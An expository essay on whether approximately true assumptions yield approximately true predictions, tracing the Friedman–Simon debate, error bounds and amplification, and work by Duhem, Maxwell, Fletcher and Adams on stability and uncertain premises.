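# Whether approximately true assumptions yield approximately true predictions

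## Friedman's case for ignoring unrealistic assumptions, and Simon's reply

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that economists need not defend their assumptions as realistic, because only the success of their predictions counts. The social scientist Herbert Simon replied at the 1962 meetings of the American Economic Association by proposing the principle of continuity of approximation. According to this principle, if real conditions come close enough to what a model assumes, the results that follow from the model will be approximately correct. Daniel Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007) reprints both the essay and the reply.

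Scientists routinely reason from assumptions they know to be false, such as frictionless surfaces in physics and managers who never miscalculate in economics. This is safe when the assumptions are nearly true, provided that small errors in assumptions can produce only small errors in predictions. If they can produce large ones, knowing that an assumption is nearly true is not enough to trust the predictions.

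### Models, assumptions and predictions

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world, precise enough to derive results from. The derivation starts from statements called assumptions and ends with statements about the world called predictions. Predictions can also be about the past. Friedman's example is a hypothesis implying that a certain event took place in 1906, which a researcher could check in the records.

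The dispute centres on the assumption that firms maximize profit. Suppose a bakery can sell as many loaves as it likes at $4 each. Each additional loaf costs more than the last, because the ovens fill up and the staff work overtime. The 200th loaf adds $3 to the bakery's costs, the 300th adds $4 and the 400th adds $5. Economists call this added cost the marginal cost, and the income from one more loaf the marginal revenue. The bakery makes the most profit if it stops at 300 loaves, where the two are equal, because each loaf up to that point brings in more than it costs and any further loaf would lose money. An economist who assumes that bakers behave this way can predict a lot without studying individual bakeries. If a rise in the price of flour adds 50 cents to the cost of every loaf, the economist would predict that the bakery will cut production to 250 loaves.

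This bakery is also a perfect competitor, meaning a firm too small to influence the price of what it sells. Like a perfect vacuum, perfect competition is an ideal type, a simplified case that real cases only approximate.

When outcomes are uncertain, economists usually assume that agents maximize expected utility instead of profit. Utility is a number representing how much an agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of the dollars gained. A certain $49 then has a utility of 7. A coin flip for $144 or nothing has an expected utility of 6, because $144 has a utility of 12 and the chance of winning it is one half. This person therefore takes the $49, even though the coin flip pays $72 on average. Friedman noted that for firms, economists more often use the average money return, but he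 did not think the choice between the two measures mattered to his argument.

### Friedman's test

Friedman was defending profit maximization against critics who had used surveys to show that businessmen do not calculate marginal costs and benefits. *The debate over F53 after fifty years* (2009) places his essay, usually called "F53", in the context of those attacks. Friedman wrote that asking businessmen how they decide tests economic theory about as well as asking octogenarians for the secret of long life tests theories of longevity.

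Friedman argued that we should instead judge a theory by its "predictive power for the class of phenomena which it is intended to ..." On this view, because the theory of the firm is meant to explain market prices and quantities, the relevant evidence is those prices and quantities, not how managers think. He also claimed, in a line his critics have quoted ever since, that in general "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions." He reasoned that an important theory explains a lot with a few forces and leaves out all other circumstances, so it must be false as a description.

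He then restated the point "less paradoxically", saying that assumptions should be judged by whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and that the only way to find out is to see whether the theory predicts accurately enough. No theory can be completely realistic, since a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Friedman expected critics to reply that they want only more realistic assumptions, not complete realism. He answered that leaving out a trader's costs is worse than leaving out his eye colour because costs make more difference to what he does, and that one learns this only by comparing how well the theory predicts with and without each factor.

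His first extended example is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body dropped near the earth's surface accelerates at a constant rate g, about 32 feet per second per second, and in t seconds it falls a distance of

s = ½gt²

A ball dropped from a roof 144 feet up should therefore land after three seconds. The formula assumes a vacuum, but the air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Whether that is close enough to zero depends on the object and the drop. The measured time for a compact ball is very near the calculated one, but the formula is wildly wrong for a feather. If the ball falls from an airplane at 30,000 feet, the formula is noticeably less accurate over the first 10,000 feet than it is for the drop from the roof.

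The air at that height is thinner, and so closer to a vacuum, yet the error is larger. According to the formula, the ball covers those 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and is moving at 800 feet per second by the end, but a real ball speeds up only until air resistance balances its weight. So ranking the cases by how far the air pressure is from zero does not even rank them by the size of the error. Friedman concluded that it makes no sense to call 15 pounds per square inch a small or a large difference from zero until one knows whether the formula works. He wrote that "the assumptions are false for a feather because the theory does not work", and not the other way round. He preferred to say that the formula does not assume a vacuum at all, but means that many bodies in ordinary air fall *as if* they were in one.

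The second example is the tobacco industry. The United States had few cigarette makers, and they sold distinct brands, so they were some way from perfect competition. Friedman suggested, without giving data, that an economist who treated them as perfect competitors all making the same product would still get broadly correct predictions of how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices.

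During the Second World War, the same firms' costs must have risen while price controls held their prices down. A perfectly competitive firm in that position would cut production, as the bakery does when flour gets more expensive. Instead, the firms kept fairly well to the legal prices and produced substantially more. Friedman attributed this to each firm's desire to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand, especially since the excess-profits tax shifted much of the cost of this kind of advertising to the government. The industry was about as far from perfect competition as before, but treating it as perfectly competitive now gave the wrong prediction.

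Friedman treated profit maximization the same way. He argued that firms behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and had solved the equations, much as an expert billiard player shoots as if he had worked out the geometry. One reason he gave was that firms that stray far from maximum returns tend to lose resources and disappear. He considered it more important that economists had applied the hypothesis to countless problems without running into contradiction, though he admitted that this evidence is "extremely hard to document".

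### Simon's X, Y and Z

Simon's reply runs to three pages, and Hausman's anthology carries it under the title *Testability and Approximation*. The economist Paul Samuelson, who spoke at the same session, had named Friedman's position the "F-twist". Simon preferred "principle of unreality". He began by splitting the theory of the firm into three propositions:

- X: businessmen want to maximize profits.
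- Y: businessmen can make, and do make, the calculations that identify the most profitable course of action.
- Z: the prices and quantities seen in markets are those that maximize the firms' profits.

X and Y are about people, and Z is about markets. Simon took Friedman to be saying that it doesn't matter if X and Y are false, as long as Z is true.

Simon credited Samuelson and the philosopher Ernest Nagel with an earlier objection to this, that a true conclusion does not show that its premises are true. From "whales are fish" and "fish live in water" it follows that whales live in water. That is true, but it would be a mistake to infer that whales also have gills. In the same way, the truth of Z would not support X and Y, nor any further consequence of X and Y that does not follow from Z alone. Economists want the theory in large part for those further consequences. From X, Y and some rules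 for adding up individual actions, they derive claims about who ends up paying a tax, and about other policy matters that they cannot test by direct observation. The main support for such claims has to come from the truth of X and Y.

Simon objected that the debate had reversed which propositions could be observed. Everyone seemed to accept that Z had been tested and that X and Y were hidden from view. "This, of course, is nonsense," he said. Nobody has observed that firms are at their profit-maximizing positions. To check this for the bakery, an observer would need to know what the baker would have earned at every other level of output, including levels the baker has never tried. Anyone testing Z would be as incapable of finding the optimum as the firm is. Simon thought the appeal to survival failed for the same reason. We cannot confirm that only profit-maximizers survive if we cannot tell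 which firms they are.

This is only partly fair to Friedman. He could test maximization by its observable consequences, such as a fall in output when costs rise, without observing a maximum. But such consequences are weaker than Z, and other theories share them. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, gave the example of demand curves, which generally slope downwards, meaning that people buy less of a thing when its price rises. Utility maximization implies this, but so do many other decision rules, as the economist Gary Becker had shown in 1962, because a higher price reduces what a given budget can buy however people make their choices. A prediction of this kind can therefore come true repeatedly without showing whether anyone is maximizing.

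X and Y, by contrast, can be checked by watching managers at work and asking what they know and what they calculate. Simon said that the "vast weight" of such evidence showed Y, at least, to be false. He cited no studies in the comment, but even Friedman agreed that businessmen do not literally solve the economist's equations. Simon had been working since the 1950s on a theory, bounded rationality, that starts from the limits of what people can know and compute.

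Simon proposed finding out by observation what is true of businessmen, calling these propositions X′ and Y′, and building a new theory of markets on them. He argued that if Z is valid, it must be because it follows from true statements about individuals together with true rules for adding them up. He said this work was already well under way after some twenty years, but conceded that it might require more observation of individuals than most economists would find comfortable.

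### Galileo and the principle of continuity

That left the comparison with physics, and the question of why an economist may not assume a perfect calculator if Galileo could assume a perfect vacuum. Simon was not satisfied with the answers he had heard at the session. He argued that Galileo studied vacuums because the real world sometimes comes close enough to one to make the assumption interesting, not because vacuums are unreal.

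Galileo's text supports this reading. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), his spokesman Salviati compares how bodies fall in media of different resistance. In quicksilver, gold sinks but all other metals and stones float. In water, a marble egg sinks a hundred times faster than a hen's egg. In air, the same two eggs land less than four finger-breadths apart after falling twenty cubits, and a ball of gold falling 100 cubits would land less than four fingers ahead of a ball of copper, a difference well under one per cent. Because the differences shrink as the resistance does, Salviati concludes that all bodies would fall at the same speed if there were no resistance. Galileo reasoned from near-vacuums to the vacuum, and a physicist who uses s = ½gt² for a ball in air reasons in the opposite direction. Both inferences rely on there being no sudden jump between a little resistance and none.

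Simon turned this into a general rule, the principle of continuity of approximation, to replace the principle of unreality. Under his rule, if "the conditions of the real world approximate sufficiently well" what an ideal type assumes, then "the derivations from these assumptions will be approximately correct." He considered unrealistic premises "a necessary evil" rather than a virtue, a concession to scientists' limited power to compute that the principle makes tolerable. He added that working scientists use the principle all the time, although the statistics of his day did not include it.

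Simon did not say how closely conditions must match the assumptions to count as "sufficiently well", or how accurate predictions must be to count as "approximately" correct. He pointed to Galileo and to what scientists do, but gave no other argument that the principle is true in general. The two halves of his comment are also in some tension. In the first half he wanted to reject Y because it is false, and in the second he accepted false assumptions that are close enough to the truth. The halves are consistent only if Y is too far from the truth to serve as an approximation, and Simon offered no measure of how far off it is.

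### Where the two men differ

Friedman and Simon disagree less about approximation than is usually suggested. Friedman asked whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations", and Simon's principle requires that they are. In a footnote to his Nobel lecture, Simon granted that Friedman had a "valid point" about falling bodies, since it makes sense to ignore air resistance when the simple law gives a good enough answer. But he objected that the conditions in which the law does so are "not at all the conditions under which it is unrealistic". For timing its fall, a cannonball dropped from a roof is very nearly in a vacuum. Both would have predicted the same landing time, but Friedman called the vacuum assumption unrealistic and useful, while Simon called it realistic enough to be useful.

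The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, argues that Friedman's essay mixes several incompatible positions, and that in one of them the approximate truth of assumptions does matter and predictions test it indirectly. How Friedman wrote the essay may partly explain this. Marcos Picchio, in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*, reports archival work showing that Friedman added the more moderate fourth part in a 1952 draft, after criticism from two colleagues. In that part, Friedman allowed that assumptions can give some indirect evidence about a theory and help to specify where it applies. He never clarified his position. Friedman (2009), in *Final word*, explained that he had decided early on not to answer critics of the essay because he would rather do economics than discuss how to do it.

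The remaining disagreement is about evidence. Friedman held that there is "no meaningful way" to compare a theory's assumptions directly with reality, so we learn whether they are close enough from the theory's predictions. Simon held that we can check the assumptions by observation. It would be different "if we had no microscopes," he said in 1978, but researchers can observe people making decisions, second by second if need be. Hausman sides with Simon. He argues that even if we only want a theory to make correct predictions of a certain kind, it does not follow that checking those predictions is the only way to assess it. He compares this to buying a used car. The buyer wants a car that drives well, but can learn something by looking under the hood as well as by taking a road test.

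The point matters most when a prediction cannot be tested beforehand, as with a policy that nobody has tried. Friedman's own examples support Simon. Physicists have a more general theory behind the simple formula for falling bodies, and Friedman acknowledged that they can use it to calculate part of the effect of the air. They can therefore tell that the formula will fail for a feather without dropping one. Friedman had no such theory for cigarettes, yet he remarked that economists "doubtless" would have recognized "before the event" that perfect competition was the wrong model for wartime price control. Presumably they would have recognized this from what they knew about cigarette firms, such as the value those firms put on their brands. Friedman would have called this professional judgment, which people acquire through experience with a theory's successes and failures and cannot fully write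 down as rules. That may be so, but it is still a judgment about how well the assumptions fit, made before the prediction has been tested.

Mäki points out a further weakness in the analogy between the vacuum and the profit-maximizing firm. Assuming a vacuum sets aside a disturbing force, air resistance, to isolate the effect of gravity, whereas assuming that firms seek maximum profit names the main force itself. The proper counterpart of the vacuum would be the assumption that no *other* motive has any effect. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, had already faulted Friedman for conflating different kinds of assumption, including the assumption that some factor has a negligible effect. Such an assumption can be strictly true of a cannonball even though there is air around it. Simon's X cannot be defended in this way, because if businessmen are not mainly after profit,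 the theory has the wrong main force. Y is a harder case. It could be read as the claim that errors of calculation have a negligible effect on what firms do, and whether that is true depends on how large the errors are and what they lead to.

Friedman himself sometimes criticized a theory before its predictions had failed. Picchio's main example is Friedman's 1967 presidential address to the American Economic Association, which attacked the way economists were using the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment. The curve still appeared to predict well at the time, at least over short periods. Friedman objected that it did not account for workers asking for higher wages when they expect prices to rise.

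## The principle of continuity of approximation, stated exactly

Simon's principle requires real conditions to match a model's assumptions "sufficiently well", and its meaning depends on how we interpret that phrase. The principle can be true by definition, a statement of continuity in the mathematical sense, or a numerical limit on how wrong a prediction can be.

Let a be the value that a model assumes, r the real value, and f the derivation that turns a value into a prediction. The model predicts f(a). If the rest of the model is right, the actual outcome is f(r). The error in the assumption is |r − a|, and the error in the prediction is then |f(r) − f(a)|.

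In the bakery example, bread sells at $4 a loaf, the 300th loaf costs $4 to make, and every further hundred loaves raise the marginal cost by $1. The model assumes that the baker makes no mistake about costs, so a = 0, and it predicts 300 loaves. Suppose the real baker thinks every loaf costs 10 cents less than it does. This baker stops at the 310th loaf, which seems to cost $4 but costs $4.10. A 10-cent error in the assumption therefore causes a 10-loaf error in the prediction.

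### Three readings of "sufficiently well"

The principle is empty if "sufficiently well" means "well enough for the prediction to be correct". Nothing could then refute it, because a defender could reply to any failed prediction that conditions had not been close enough. Friedman could have accepted this version, since he too decided whether air was close enough to a vacuum by seeing whether the formula worked. In a footnote to his essay, which Hausman reprints, he criticized another economist for classifying markets by whether certain numbers were "large" or "small", and wrote that nobody can decide this "on a purely abstract level".

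Read as continuity, the principle makes a real claim. For every tolerance ε in the prediction, however small, there is some tolerance δ greater than zero in the assumption such that

if |r − a| < δ, then |f(r) − f(a)| < ε.

The principle can be false. Suppose trains leave every hour, and a model assumes that a passenger reaches the platform at exactly 9:00, just in time to catch the nine o'clock train. A passenger who is a second late misses it and arrives an hour later than predicted. No limit on the error in the assumed time, however small, guarantees a prediction accurate to within half an hour. If the model had assumed 8:55, any delay of less than five minutes would have made no difference. Whether a derivation is continuous can therefore depend on the value assumed.

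On the strongest reading, the principle gives a usable bound. There is a known number L such that, for all real values within a stated range,

|f(r) − f(a)| ≤ L × |r − a|.

L is an upper bound on the ratio of the prediction error to the assumption error. For the bakery, L is 100 loaves per dollar. A researcher who finds that bakers misjudge their costs by at most 10 cents can say, before measuring output, that it will be within 10 loaves of the prediction. If the marginal cost rose by only 10 cents per hundred loaves, L would be 1,000 loaves per dollar, and a 10-cent mistake would shift output by 100 loaves.

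A bound of this kind guarantees continuity, because we can choose δ = ε/L, but a function can be continuous without having one. The square root function is continuous at zero, but an input of 0.0001 instead of zero gives an output of 0.01, a hundred times larger, and an input of 0.000001 gives 0.001, a thousand times larger. The amplification grows without limit as the input error shrinks, so no L works. This matters for ideal types because many set something to exactly zero, such as friction or the cost of trading.

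### What Simon needs against Friedman

Friedman could also have accepted continuity without changing his method. Continuity guarantees that some tolerance exists but does not specify its size. An economist who knows only that managers' errors are harmless below some unknown level still has to find out whether the errors are below it, and the obvious way is to check whether the predictions come true.

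To defend a claim that nobody can test directly, Simon had to compare the errors he observed in managers with the largest errors under which the claim would still hold, and for that he needed the bound. A rough ceiling on L would have been enough if he could get it without relying on the success of the prediction in question, but he did not supply one.

Simon's closing remarks suggest that he saw the gap. He complained that statisticians had taken over the word "significant" to mean "unlikely to have arisen by chance", when what matters about an ideal type is whether its distance from reality is "beyond the limits of our tolerance". Suppose a model predicts that bakeries produce an average of 300 loaves, and a survey of 10,000 bakeries finds an average of 301. The difference could easily be statistically significant with so many bakeries, though hardly anyone would care about it. A survey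 of only five bakeries averaging 330 loaves might not show a statistically significant difference, even though an error of 30 loaves would make the prediction useless. Simon said that ideal types would not get proper methodological treatment until statisticians formalized tolerance. He added that the session had identified this problem without solving it.

L is also specific to a derivation, so an assumption that is close enough for one prediction may be too far off for another. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, uses this point against Friedman's suggestion that the success of economic hypotheses in other areas indirectly supports the hypothesis that more competitive labour markets have less racial and religious discrimination. The post argues that the same idealization can be an acceptable approximation in one context and a serious distortion in another,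 so without independent evidence, its success in the first is "no reason at all" to rely on it in the second. That is a little too strong. Success elsewhere is some evidence if the two derivations are similar enough to have similar amplification, but anyone relying on it has to show that they are.

### Two equations that are almost the same

Even a derivation that is continuous everywhere can be useless in practice. Consider these two equations:

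x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.0001y = 0.0001, so y = 1 and x = 1. If the last number changes from 2.0001 to 2.0002, the subtraction leaves 0.0001y = 0.0002, so y = 2 and x = 0. A change of 0.0001 in one number therefore changes both x and y by 1, which is 10,000 times as much.

If b stands for the last number, then y = 10,000 × (b − 2). This is a straight line, so it is continuous, and it has a known bound, L = 10,000. But to get y right to within 0.01, one must know b to within a millionth.

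To see where the trouble comes from, suppose that x is the price of a kilo of flour and y the price of a kilo of sugar. The first receipt is for a kilo of each and totals $2. The second is for a kilo of flour and 1.0001 kilos of sugar, so it adds almost no information. We can work out the separate prices only from the difference between the totals, which is a hundredth of a cent and disappears if the shop rounds to the nearest cent. If the second customer had bought two kilos of sugar instead, the total would have been $3, and a one-cent error in it would have changed each price we calculated by only a cent.

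The solution to the altered equations, x = 0 and y = 2, also nearly satisfies the original ones. It fits the first exactly and misses the second by 0.0001. A system can therefore nearly meet a model's conditions and still be far from the model's predictions.

### How errors grow along a chain

Most predictions take more than one step, and the result of each step becomes an assumption in the next. If the first step multiplies the error by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together multiply it by at most L₁ × L₂. Ten steps that each double the error multiply it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which turns an error of 1% into one of 1,024%. Ten steps that each halve the error reduce 1% to about 0.001%.

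The problem gets worse if each step also adds its own error. Suppose an argument starts with an error of 1% and each step adds another 1%. If each step also doubles the error it receives, the total after ten steps is 2,047%. If each step halves it instead, the total never reaches 2%, however long the argument. A long argument is therefore a problem only if nothing along the way damps the errors, and the same is true of theories of AI that stack one idealization on another.

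These figures are worst cases. The product of the ceilings is an upper limit on the error, which may be smaller because errors can cancel and a step may amplify less than its ceiling allows. Still, the error is easy to overlook in a long calculation. In a 1923 passage quoted in Barberousse's *La valeur de la connaissance approchée* (2008), the French mathematician Émile Borel observed that a calculation needs precise figures, so people put them in even when they know the quantities poorly. The longer the calculation, the less accurate the result is likely to be, and the more time people have to forget that the data were imprecise and to trust the result because the arithmetic is correct.

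Borel had given an extreme example ten years earlier. He considered a particle bouncing among fixed obstacles, like a gas molecule, and a small region of possible starting states. After a thousand collisions, which take about a millionth of a second, the region has split into 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sheets, each 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ thick, which is a factor of ten per collision. Borel also calculated that moving one gram of matter by one centimetre in a distant star changes the gravitational field on Earth by much more than one part in 10¹⁰⁰. At a factor of ten per collision, a disturbance of one part in 10¹⁰⁰ would grow as large as the quantity being predicted after about a hundred collisions.

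### Maxwell, Duhem and Reichenbach

Physicists and philosophers had stated versions of Simon's principle long before 1962, and several were more careful than Simon about its limits. In *Matter and Motion* (1877), James Clerk Maxwell separated two maxims that people tend to confuse. The first is that the same causes always produce the same effects. The second is that *like* causes produce like effects, which he wrote holds only if a slight change at the start leads to no more than a slight change at the end. He thought many physical processes meet this condition, but gave railway points as an exception, because a small displacement sends a train into another one. Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, considers this the first clear statement of the idea, after vaguer ones by Kepler and Leibniz.

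Maxwell suspected that the exceptions are most common in living things and human affairs. In *Determinism and Free Will*, an 1873 essay, he described "singular points" at which influences too small for any finite being to take into account can have results of the greatest importance. One of his examples is the little spore that blights all the potatoes. He claimed that the higher the rank of a thing, the more singular points it has, and that all great human achievements depend on exploiting them. He offered this as an observation, without proof. If he was right, economists have less reason than physicists to take Simon's principle for granted.

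The French physicist Pierre Duhem turned the idea into a requirement in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, first published in 1906. He started from the fact that a measurement never picks out a single number. A reading of 10°C fits 9.99°C and 10.01°C equally well if the thermometer cannot distinguish them. A physicist therefore puts a bundle of values into a theory and gets a bundle of results. The deduction is useful if the instruments cannot distinguish those results, because it then gives one definite prediction. If they can, the theory has predicted several different outcomes.

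Duhem's example was the melting point of ice, which falls by about 0.0075°C for each atmosphere of added pressure, so physicists know L in this case. If a gauge leaves the pressure uncertain by ten atmospheres, the predicted melting points spread over 0.075°C, which is too much for a physicist whose thermometer reads hundredths of a degree. With a gauge good to one atmosphere, the spread is under a hundredth of a degree, and the deduction becomes useful. Duhem concluded that the same deduction can be useful in one laboratory but not in another, and that its usefulness can change as instruments improve. He added that for some deductions no improvement will be enough, as with the path of a body sliding on a certain curved surface that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard had studied.

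Duhem held that one must prove both that a true assumption leads to a true conclusion and that the conclusion "remains approximately exact" when the assumption "is only approximately true". The second requirement is continuity. He also asked how large the error in the result can be given the precision of the data, and how precise the data must be for a desired accuracy in the result. He was thus asking for the usable bound more than fifty years before Simon proposed his principle. He warned that such proofs can be harder than ordinary mathematics. Barberousse adds that no general method for them exists, so one has to construct each proof from the details of the case.

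The principle closest to Simon's wording comes from a 1956 book by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen later named it the Principle of Approximation. According to this principle, whatever follows from the ideal case also follows, at least approximately, from "an approximation to the ideal case." Fletcher reports van Fraassen's point that the principle cannot apply to every condition and that context determines where it applies. Simon's version has no such restriction, and as a claim about all models and all predictions it is false, because the railway passenger is a counterexample.

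### Fletcher's principle of stability

Fletcher, a philosopher of physics, builds on Duhem. Under his principle of stability, we may infer from a model that the thing it represents has a property only if that model and all sufficiently similar ones have the property. He calls such a property stable.

The prediction that the bakery will make between 290 and 310 loaves is stable, but the prediction that it will make exactly 300 is unstable, because a model with slightly different costs gives 299 or 301. When a derivation is continuous, any prediction that leaves some margin around the calculated value is stable. The claim that a model is exactly right is normally unstable, because it would be false if a nearby model were the right one. Fletcher's principle therefore implies that we are not entitled to make that claim even if it is true.

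Fletcher derives the principle from three others, to which he thinks people commit themselves when they use models to reason about the world:

- Justification: we may infer only what is licensed by the models that adequately represent the phenomenon. If several represent it equally well, we may infer only what they have in common.
- Similarity: models count as similar to the extent that the phenomena they represent are similar.
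- Imprecision: if we are justified in using a model to infer that a phenomenon has a property, then sufficiently similar phenomena have it too.

Suppose we are justified in inferring a property from a model. By Imprecision, sufficiently similar phenomena also have the property. By Similarity, models similar to ours represent those phenomena. Any of these models could have represented our own phenomenon equally well, so by Justification we can infer the property only if they all have it. The property is therefore stable.

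The two receipts show how the same model can support some conclusions and not others. If the shop rounds the second total to $2.00, an equation with a total of 2.0001 fits the receipt as well as one with 2.0002. The first gives a sugar price of $1 a kilo and the second gives $2, so we can't infer either price. But both solutions satisfy x + y = 2, so we can still infer that a kilo of each costs $2 in total.

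Fletcher compares his argument to the philosopher Hasok Chang's account of counting. Nobody has to count, but anyone who does must assume that the things counted are separate from one another. In the same way, anyone who reasons about the world through models must accept Justification, and anyone who also reasons about similar cases must accept Similarity. Fletcher is more cautious about Imprecision, which he treats as closer to a hypothesis that explains why our measurements and representations always contain some error. Imprecision is the weak point of the argument because it is close to the conclusion itself, applied to phenomena instead of models, so someone who doubted the principle of stability would probably doubt Imprecision too.

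Fletcher answers two objections, one of which is that some data contain no imprecision. If untreated rabbits have litters averaging 6 kits and rabbits given a fertility treatment have litters averaging 10, the counts are exact. He replies that similarity depends on what we can measure. If we can tell every value apart from every other, only 6 itself is "sufficiently similar" to 6, and Imprecision holds trivially. This rescues the principle but makes it trivial too, since every property is stable when a model has no neighbours.

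The other objection concerns inverse problems, in which scientists reason backwards from effects to causes. Geophysicists infer the density of the earth's interior from the seismic waves that earthquakes produce. Arbitrarily small changes in the wave data can lead to arbitrarily large changes in the inferred densities, so similar phenomena seem to correspond to very different models, contrary to Similarity. Fletcher answers that geophysicists first restrict the problem, for example by excluding densities that vary wildly over short distances, because they do not trust the raw solutions. This restriction makes the answer stable. As he says, this is a good example of scientists following his principle, but the stability now depends on an added assumption about the earth, which needs its own support.

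Fletcher does not claim that unstable things cannot exist. Some early theorists of dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule, held that a good model must be stable. Later theorists rejected this as a "stability dogma" because it confuses what we can infer with what is possible.

### Enough for trust, or merely required for it

Simon and Reichenbach held that a prediction will be approximately right if reality is close enough to the assumptions, which is a sufficient condition. Duhem and Fletcher gave a necessary condition for being justified in drawing a conclusion, namely that it still holds when the assumptions change slightly. One condition can hold without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both involve small changes.

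A prediction can be stable and wrong. Suppose flour becomes more expensive and a profit-maximizing model predicts that a bakery will cut production from 300 loaves to about 250. Models with slightly different costs predict nearly the same cut. But the owner runs the bakery to keep relatives employed, and keeps making 300 loaves. The prediction passes Fletcher's test but is wrong because the real bakery is not close to any of the models. Conversely, someone who solves the equations for flour and sugar with the figure 2.0001 might happen to get both prices right, even though the receipt does not justify the answer.

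Fletcher's condition has the same weakness as continuity. In his mathematical version, a property is stable if it holds in *some* neighbourhood of the model, and with the usual measure of distance that neighbourhood may be as small as we like. "Sugar costs between 90 cents and $1.10" is then a stable prediction of the two equations because it holds whenever the second total is within a thousandth of a cent of $2.0001, even though no shop prints totals that precisely. Duhem's requirement is stricter because the prediction must hold across the whole range of values that the actual instruments cannot rule out.

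To trust a prediction in advance, we therefore need to know how much error in the assumptions is tolerable, and we need evidence that the actual errors are no larger. We get the first from L, which was 100 loaves per dollar for the bakery, and the second from the observed error, which was 10 cents. Simon proposed observing businessmen to collect evidence about the errors, but he had no figure for how much a given error would change the predictions of economic theory.

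## What "approximately true" can mean, and what deduction preserves

The bound L relates an error in one number to an error in another, but many assumptions are sentences. "Bakers maximize profit" could be approximately true in at least three senses. Every baker might produce close to the most profitable number of loaves. Most bakers might produce exactly that number while a few are far off. Or the evidence might make it highly probable that all of them produce exactly that number.

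Economists derive predictions from such assumptions by deduction. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its assumptions are true. Validity alone guarantees nothing about the conclusion when the assumptions are only approximately true. What deduction preserves in that case depends on the sense of "approximately".

### Close in value

Suppose 100 people stand in a line and each is exactly as tall as the next. It follows that the first is as tall as the last. If neighbours can differ by up to 1 cm, each of the 99 premises is still close to the truth, but the errors can add up, so the first person could be 99 cm taller than the last.

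Valid deduction does not preserve closeness in value, even with two premises and tiny errors. Suppose Ann is 180.5 cm tall. "Ann is exactly 180 cm tall" and "Ann is exactly 181 cm tall" are each wrong by only half a centimetre, but they contradict each other. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so together they entail every statement, however inaccurate.

*On Approximate Truth* (Osherson and colleagues, 1989) defines a sentence as approximately true if it is exactly true in some structure that approximates the real one, roughly a slightly altered version of the world. Both sentences about Ann meet this definition, but no single altered version makes both true. If one altered version does make all the premises true, every valid conclusion is true in that version too. A consistent model of a market can be read as such a version.

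This shows only that the conclusion holds in a world near ours, and which worlds count as near depends on how we measure distance. When the second receipt for flour and sugar changed by a hundredth of a cent, the receipts in the old and new worlds were almost identical, but the prices were far apart. Osherson and colleagues also prove that, in a formal language with a symbol for "approximately true", no mechanical procedure can list all the theorems, so nobody can write a complete set of rules for reasoning with their notion.

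### True in most cases

Suppose a city has 1,000 firms, of which 99% want to maximize profit and 99% calculate correctly. At most 10 firms lack each trait, so at least 980 have both. This conclusion is safe because it is about the same 1,000 firms as the premises.

Assumptions that are true of nearly all firms may not hold for a smaller group. If 10 of the firms are bakeries, the exceptions could be those 10. A prediction about bread based on these assumptions would then be wrong for every firm it concerns.

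Totals can be wrong as well. Suppose 990 small firms in a city employ 10 people each and 10 large ones employ 990 each. The large firms then employ half of the city's workers. If they are the exceptions, an assumption that holds for 99% of firms holds for the employers of only 50% of workers. An economist using such an assumption has to know something about which cases are the exceptions, as well as how many there are.

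### Highly probable

For probability there is a general result, which the logician Ernest Adams made the basis of his work on reasoning from uncertain premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces it to a 1966 paper by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. If the uncertainty u of a statement is the probability that it is false, then the conclusion C of a valid argument with premises A₁ to Aₙ satisfies

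u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives the example of a student who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will lecture, and then meets Bright hurrying the other way. If the student is 99% sure of the notice and 99% sure that Bright is not lecturing, he should be at least 98% sure that Dullard will lecture.

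With 10 premises that each have a probability of 0.999, the uncertainties add up to 0.01, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.99. With 1,000 such premises, they add up to 1, so the lower bound falls to zero. A lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. For each ticket, the premise that it will lose has a probability of 0.999. The probability that the first 10 tickets all lose is exactly 0.99, and the probability that all 1,000 lose is zero.

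If the premises were independent, so that the failure of one did not change the probability of the others, we could multiply their probabilities. Ten premises would still give about 0.99, but 1,000 would give about 0.37 instead of zero. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), point out that independence is an assumption about the world and needs evidence. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but gets all its force from that assumption.

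A conclusion can be more certain if it does not need every premise to be true. Adams and Levine imagine a survey in which 1,000 people report being Democrats and each report has a 2% chance of being wrong. "All 1,000 are Democrats" has no guaranteed minimum probability above zero, because the uncertainties add up to 20, which is more than 1. But "more than 900 are Democrats" is at least 80% probable. On average, 20 reports are wrong, and a greater than 20% chance of 100 or more being wrong would push that average above 20. Similarly, a prediction that needs only most firms to maximize profit is safer than one that needs every firm to.

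High probability is thus the only one of the three senses in which continuity holds for every valid argument. If each of n premises has uncertainty below ε/n, the conclusion's uncertainty is below ε. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this continuity property can define validity, because in the standard logic of "and", "or" and "not" the arguments that have it are exactly the valid ones.

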